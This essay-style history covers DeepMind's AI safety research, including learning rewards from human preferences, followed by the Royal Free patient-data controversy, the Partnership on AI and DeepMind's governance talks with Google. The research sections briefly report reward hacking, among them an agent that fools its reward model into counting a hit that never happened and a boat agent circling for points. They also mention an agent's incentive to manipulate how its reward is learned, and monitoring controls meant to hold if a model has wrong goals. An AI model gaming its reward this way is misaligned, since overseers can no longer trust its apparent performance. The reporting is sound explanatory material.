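Side effects show why these problems are hard. If the designers penalised the robot for every change to the office since the start, it would also try to stop people from changing anything. They could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, which is better, but doing nothing is not safe for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

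Orseau and Armstrong had assumed a correct reward and proved theorems about one property. Amodei and colleagues treated wrong rewards as a central problem and suggested experiments on existing systems, but proved no comparable theorems. They considered MIRI's work more philosophical than their own. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016), written a few months before she joined DeepMind, Krakovna called their paper a milestone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the paper's five problems with real cases to find what such frameworks leave out.

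### Why Leike turned to experiments

Leike had gone to the Future of Humanity Institute to do theory but changed his mind, for reasons he gave in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). When he began his doctorate, he said, nobody knew what AGI would look like, so he chose something general that would not go out of date. Then DeepMind's systems learned to play Atari video games and beat Lee Sedol at Go, which convinced him that reinforcement learning with neural networks "was going somewhere".

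His mathematical tools did not work well on such systems. Most proofs about reinforcement learning, like those for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, assume a table of states. When a program estimates values with a formula instead, learning can break down completely even with only two states, and neural networks are far more complicated than those formulas. Researchers could still observe what an existing agent did. Leike said his mistake had been to get lost in technical details that matter for publishing a paper but teach little about real systems.

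In his last theory papers, Leike was already turning to the question of where rewards come from. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) describes a workshop paper by Armstrong and Leike about an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. Such an agent may have an incentive to manipulate the learning process.

### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic of DeepMind published an experiment on learning rewards with three researchers at OpenAI. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw a reward function. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour. Three processes ran at the same time:

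1. The agent acted, and adjusted its policy to collect as much *predicted* reward as it could.
2. The program chose pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and sent them to a person.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict reward from the person's choices.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The probability that the person prefers the first is then

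P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 3 and 2, the model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the model so that the choices people made become more probable. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every probability at 95%. They usually trained three reward models and asked about the clips on which their predictions differed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

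They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. The games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro it beat a standard agent that could see the score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing other cars. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

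The method also taught agents behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In the experiments with human feedback, people spent 30 minutes to 5 hours on each task and judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

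The feedback had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Leike described a later agent that found a similar loophole in the game Hero, where shooting spiders earns points. It stood next to a spider, began to shoot and turned away, and the reward model counted a hit that never happened. A person who is still giving feedback can correct this, but only if they can tell that the behaviour is wrong.

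### Can safety and capability be separated?

In 2016, Leike wrote on his website that he worked on problems "orthogonal to capability", such as how to find a good objective function and how to keep an agent from satisfying it in a degenerate way. He meant that an agent's goal is a separate question from its skill at reaching it. In an example from OpenAI, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race, and a more skilful agent with the same reward would only have collected more points.

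Safety and capability are separate questions, but answers to safety questions often improve capability too. Without a way to learn rewards, DeepMind and OpenAI would have struggled to train the backflip, and Christiano and colleagues presented their method partly as a way to use reinforcement learning on more tasks. By 2023, training on human feedback was a popular way to improve language models. Safe interruptibility fits Leike's description better, since it doesn't help an agent earn more reward.

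Leike soon distinguished less sharply between AI and AI safety, telling Wiblin that they are not two different things and that researchers approach both with the same tools. Legg went further in his interview with Patel, arguing that a system can't be consistently ethical without a good model of the world and good reasoning, which makes ethics "a capabilities thing to some extent". Patel objected that a system could understand ethics well and still follow the wrong principles. Legg replied that people would have to specify the principles and keep checking the system's reasoning, which is a separate problem from making it more capable.

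### The group after 2017

By December 2019, DeepMind's technical AGI safety team had three parts. One studied agents' incentives, another analysed how existing agents make decisions, and the third, led by Leike, worked on reward learning. Leike wanted to extend the 2017 method to tasks that people can't judge unaided. For example, a person evaluating a computer chip designed by an AI system might use other AI systems that each report on one aspect, such as heat or speed. He said this was still only an idea, and that nobody had done much work on how errors would build up from one level to the next.

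Leike left for OpenAI in 2021 and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Legg became chief AGI scientist when DeepMind merged with Google Brain in April 2023. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", has since become Google DeepMind's director of AI safety and alignment.

Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, told Wiblin in December 2025 that the team's main difficulty was now putting ideas into practice rather than finding them. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else. Shah therefore wanted more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who wanted to write a cool research paper. He also said that research on fixing current models' faults looks very similar to capabilities research. He expected that, in the medium term, the company would probably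 argue that Gemini is safe to use internally by showing that monitoring and other controls would work even if the model had the wrong goals.

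## Patient data, the Partnership on AI and the talks with Google

DeepMind's safety researchers were its own employees, so they did not provide outside oversight. That came mainly through a hospital project in London, and most of it came late. DeepMind also helped found the Partnership on AI, an industry body with a list of principles, and asked Google to accept a board that neither company would control.

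### The Royal Free agreement

In July 2015, clinicians from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which ran three hospitals, approached DeepMind about software for detecting acute kidney injury (AKI). A similar project at University College London had just ended. Doctors link AKI to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK.

The two sides signed an eight-page agreement on 29 September 2015. The fullest chronology comes from a High Court judge, Williams (2023), in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor*, who relied heavily on statements by Cían Hughes, a doctor who had helped to develop DeepMind's app. The agreement went well beyond kidneys, allowing DeepMind to build tools for "detection, diagnosis and decision support" across a range of illnesses and organs, on a platform called Patient Rescue. The hospitals would supply five years of records and a live feed, and DeepMind would return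 or destroy all identifiable data after two years.

Whenever one of the hospitals admitted a patient, ordered a test or received a result, its computers generated a message. The message could include the patient's name, address, date of birth and ethnic origin, and sometimes a clinician's notes. DeepMind received these messages as well as codes for past diagnoses and procedures. The data could include people who had never visited the hospitals, because the trust's laboratories also tested blood for local GPs. The records covered about 1.6 million people. Nobody asked them for consent, told them about the transfer or gave them a chance to opt out.

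Williams dates the transfer to October 2015. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, put the start at 18 November. On either date, the app was more than a year from regular use. Hughes explained that the trust already had a data feed running to University College London and found it easier to redirect the feed than to shut it down and build another. He added that everyone had expected the app to be ready sooner. The patients' lawyers did not accept that this justified moving so many records so early.

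DeepMind announced the project on 24 February 2016 without mentioning how much data it held. The public learned the scale on 29 April, when New Scientist published an investigation by Hodson. In June, a freedom of information request revealed a second document, a five-year memorandum from January 2016. The memorandum, which was not legally binding, described plans for predicting deaths and readmissions and for managing beds. The trust's reasons for the partnership included "reputational gain" from working with DeepMind.

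### What the app did

The app, Streams, ran on iPhones that only certain clinicians could use. It took test results for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly, and applied a decision tree the NHS had prescribed for hospitals nationwide. If a patient's creatinine had changed in a worrying way over time, the app alerted a clinician. It also showed the patient's history, which clinicians had previously had to collect from several computer systems.

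The decision tree is a fixed set of rules and involves no AI. DeepMind had also considered using machine learning to predict kidney injury, because the national rules missed some cases and misjudged the severity of others. In October 2015 it asked an NHS research ethics committee to approve a study, and the committee did so two weeks later. Under the application, DeepMind would first anonymise the records or replace names with codes.

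Google and DeepMind told the High Court that they never pursued this wider project and used the trust's records only for Streams. The patients' lawyers could not contradict this but complained that the companies gave little detail about when or why they had dropped the project. A later audit by the law firm Linklaters, commissioned and published by the Royal Free London trust, also found that DeepMind used patient information only to provide Streams.

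### The argument over direct care

Staff who treat a patient can share that patient's records with each other without asking, because accepting treatment implies consent to this. British guidelines call this *direct care*. Using identifiable records for research or planning normally requires explicit consent or special approval. DeepMind and the trust had neither for the full set of records and relied on direct care.

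Powles, a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hodson objected that most of the patients would never need the app. The trust had stated that AKI affects more than one in six inpatients, so perhaps five in six had no relevant treatment to justify sharing their records, although Powles and Hodson admitted that the proportion was very unclear. Some patients had never had the blood test the alerts depend on, and others had died. Powles and Hodson argued that if the possibility of future kidney trouble was enough to justify sharing records, DeepMind could hold those of everyone in the NHS.

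DeepMind's clinicians and advisers sent the journal a long rebuttal, which *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018) reprinted in full. They argued that no hospital can tell in advance who will develop AKI. A fit 25-year-old can get it after appendicitis, and about a quarter of elderly people with a broken hip do. Record systems routinely keep data on past patients in case they return, and a GP surgery stores the records of everyone on its list, including healthy people. They also thought Powles and Hodson had misunderstood the direct care rule. The direct care relationship is between a patient and a clinician, they wrote, and a company that stores data for the clinician does not need one of its own.

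This is a good answer for a working app, because Streams has to compare a new creatinine result with older ones, which must be there before the patient falls ill. But DeepMind held the records for more than a year before clinicians began to use Streams in routine care in early 2017, whereas a GP's record system helps to treat patients for as long as it holds their data. Streams was still being tested during that year, and the regulators' objections were mainly about the testing.

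### Who could have stopped the transfer

Several public bodies had authority over parts of the project, but DeepMind and the trust consulted none of them before the data was transferred. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. The Health Research Authority can provide a way to use confidential records without consent. The medicines regulator registers medical devices, including some apps.

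According to Powles and Hodson, the only third-party check was of computer security. DeepMind filled in a standard self-assessment form, which NHS Digital reviewed in December 2015, after the data had been transferred. A privacy assessment was begun nine days after the agreement was signed, and it did not consider the historical records. Regulators had some effect once they knew about the project. In July 2016, DeepMind stopped using Streams until it had registered the app with the medicines regulator.

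When DeepMind launched its health division in February 2016, it also announced a panel of unpaid outsiders to scrutinise the division's work. This was unusual, and *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) calls it an innovative approach for a technology company. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the panel, and its members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet. But DeepMind chose the members, and it had already held the patient data for several months when it announced them.

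The panel's main tool was a public annual report. medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, complained that the first report, published in July 2017, answered "none of the obvious questions" about unlawful copying. The second report was tougher, and according to Science|Business, the panel wanted DeepMind to explain how it would make money and what data it could ever pass to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

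### The Information Commissioner's ruling

The ICO announced its findings on 3 July 2017, twenty months after the transfer. Its *Royal Free* (2017) reported that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act and that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information. The ICO found breaches of four of the Act's eight principles, those on fair and lawful use, excessive data, people's rights and security. It did not accept that testing an app on these records was direct care.

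The ICO could impose penalties of up to £500,000. Instead it asked the trust to sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and pay for an independent audit.

The ICO ruled against the trust alone because it considered the trust the *data controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, and DeepMind a *data processor*, which only follows the controller's instructions. Powles and Hodson had doubted this division. They cited the ICO's own example of a car rental firm that hires a company to track its cars. The rental firm decides on the purpose, but the tracking company is more than a processor because it uses its own secret methods to choose what to collect and how to analyse it. They thought DeepMind was arguably a joint controller because it had structured the records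 and designed the app. If so, it would have shared the main legal responsibility.

DeepMind responded the same day. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that the company had underestimated the rules on patient data and had built Streams for clinicians without thinking enough about patients. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. By then DeepMind had replaced the 2015 agreement with a much more detailed contract and had begun publishing its contracts with other hospitals.

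Suleyman and King also wrote that nobody had raised any issue about data security. That seems to conflict with the ICO's finding on the security principle, although this principle also covers a controller's contract with its processor, and they conceded that the contract had been too vague. No one had reported a leak. DeepMind kept the data on its own servers in a guarded data centre, and few employees had access.

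Google and DeepMind later told the High Court that the ICO had misunderstood the tests. They argued that although all the records were in the system, clinicians had opened those of only 200 to 300 kidney patients, and that DeepMind had used invented records for the earlier tests. This is relevant to how much harm the project did, but it does not explain why the other records had to be in the system during the tests.

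The official bodies never fully agreed. Linklaters concluded in May 2018 that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence, even during testing. The National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality, disagreed in a letter to the ICO that August. Caldicott (2016) had earlier told the trust that she appreciated the benefits of such apps but that their makers had to use patient data openly and securely. In July 2019, the ICO said it had no outstanding concerns about Streams's current use of data, which left its finding about the tests in place.

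DeepMind had assured the public that patient data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". In November 2018 it announced that the Streams app and its team would move to Google Health, and the trust signed new agreements with Google the following September. The move did not in itself link medical records to Google accounts, but patients who had been reassured by DeepMind's separateness now had to rely on Google.

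Nurses reported that Streams saved them up to two hours a day, and Hughes estimated that it had sent 52,000 alerts. The trust nevertheless stopped using it to detect AKI in about November 2019 and had abandoned it altogether by January 2023.

### The patients' lawsuit

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 for misuse of private information, on behalf of all 1.6 million people. English law allows one person to represent others without their signing up, but only if they all have the same interest in the claim. To meet this condition, Prismall's lawyers asked only for the compensation that every patient would be due.

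The case therefore depended on the patient with the weakest claim. Williams imagined someone who had visited a hospital once about nothing sensitive, whose record did not mention the condition, who was not upset by the transfer and who might have posted about the visit on social media. That person had no realistic prospect of winning, so in May 2023 Williams threw out the claim for everyone.

The Court of Appeal upheld this decision in December 2024. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024), the judges accepted that patients can normally expect identifiable information in their medical notes to stay private, but not always. They did not decide whether DeepMind had wronged Prismall or any other patient with a stronger claim. A patient could still have sued alone, but few people would pay for a lawsuit over losing control of one medical record.

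### The Partnership on AI

During the ICO's investigation, DeepMind helped to found the Partnership on AI, a body concerned with the conduct of AI companies. It announced the partnership with Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 28 September 2016, with Suleyman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz as interim co-chairs. The companies planned a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members. Their tenets included protecting people's privacy and security, sharing research openly and being accountable to a broad range of people.

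The tenets gave the partnership no power to inspect a member's projects or punish a member for a breach. The Royal Free affair was an early test. In October 2017, medConfidential (2017) wrote to the charities and other civil society groups in the partnership and asked whether these were "the actions you expect from corporate Partners". The ICO had already ruled on the law, so medConfidential did not want the partnership to do so. It complained about how DeepMind had dealt with the public afterwards.

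The letter's main example was medConfidential's question about whether DeepMind had ever fed Royal Free data to an AI system. In mid-2016 the company publicly answered no. By late 2017, according to the letter, the answer had become "not in 2015" and "no research project is underway". The Linklaters audit later supported DeepMind on the substance, at least for Streams, so the changing answers may have been only careless wording. But members of the partnership had no way to check for themselves.

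medConfidential was not hostile to the partnership. It called its work vital, welcomed the involvement of civil society and praised a DeepMind project for keeping a verifiable log of how patient data is used. Its objection was that misleading the public had no consequences. Access Now, a digital rights group, came to a harsher conclusion when it resigned from the partnership in October 2020, stating that it had not found that the partnership changed the attitudes of its member companies. The partnership has since published guidance on subjects such as synthetic media and the release of large AI models, which companies are free to follow or ignore.

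### The talks with Google

DeepMind's founders wanted much stronger oversight for AGI than the partnership could offer. Google had agreed to an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014. Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, recounts how a meeting of the safety board in August 2015 failed and how the founders then tried to negotiate a replacement, in talks called Project Mario. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. By the summer of 2016, the two sides had a term sheet outlining the main terms of a deal. Google raised objections that November, and the talks eventually failed.

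Such a board would have had nine members, with three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If it decided by simple majority, DeepMind and Alphabet would each have needed the votes of at least two independents to prevail in a disagreement. DeepMind's founders would no longer have had to trust Google alone with a technology that Legg considered a threat to human survival, but they could not have made decisions alone either.

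Alphabet had more to lose, because it owned DeepMind and was paying for its work, yet would have needed the consent of outsiders with no duty to its shareholders to use the most valuable thing DeepMind might ever make. Google could also reasonably ask why three unelected people should be trusted with AGI more than a company that answers to courts and regulators. The founders' case was strongest if AGI was near and dangerous. Anyone who doubted that would see the plan as a subsidiary's attempt to escape its owner's control.

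Outsiders could not weigh these arguments at the time because the talks were private. The Royal Free agreement became public within seven months, partly because a hospital trust has to answer freedom of information requests. Google and DeepMind do not have to, and the public learned of their negotiations only years later.

The conditions of the 2014 sale have also weakened. DeepMind lost its separate status in the 2023 merger with Google Brain. The founders had reportedly ruled out military use, but in May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025, Google revised its published AI principles, dropping a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should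 work together to support national security.
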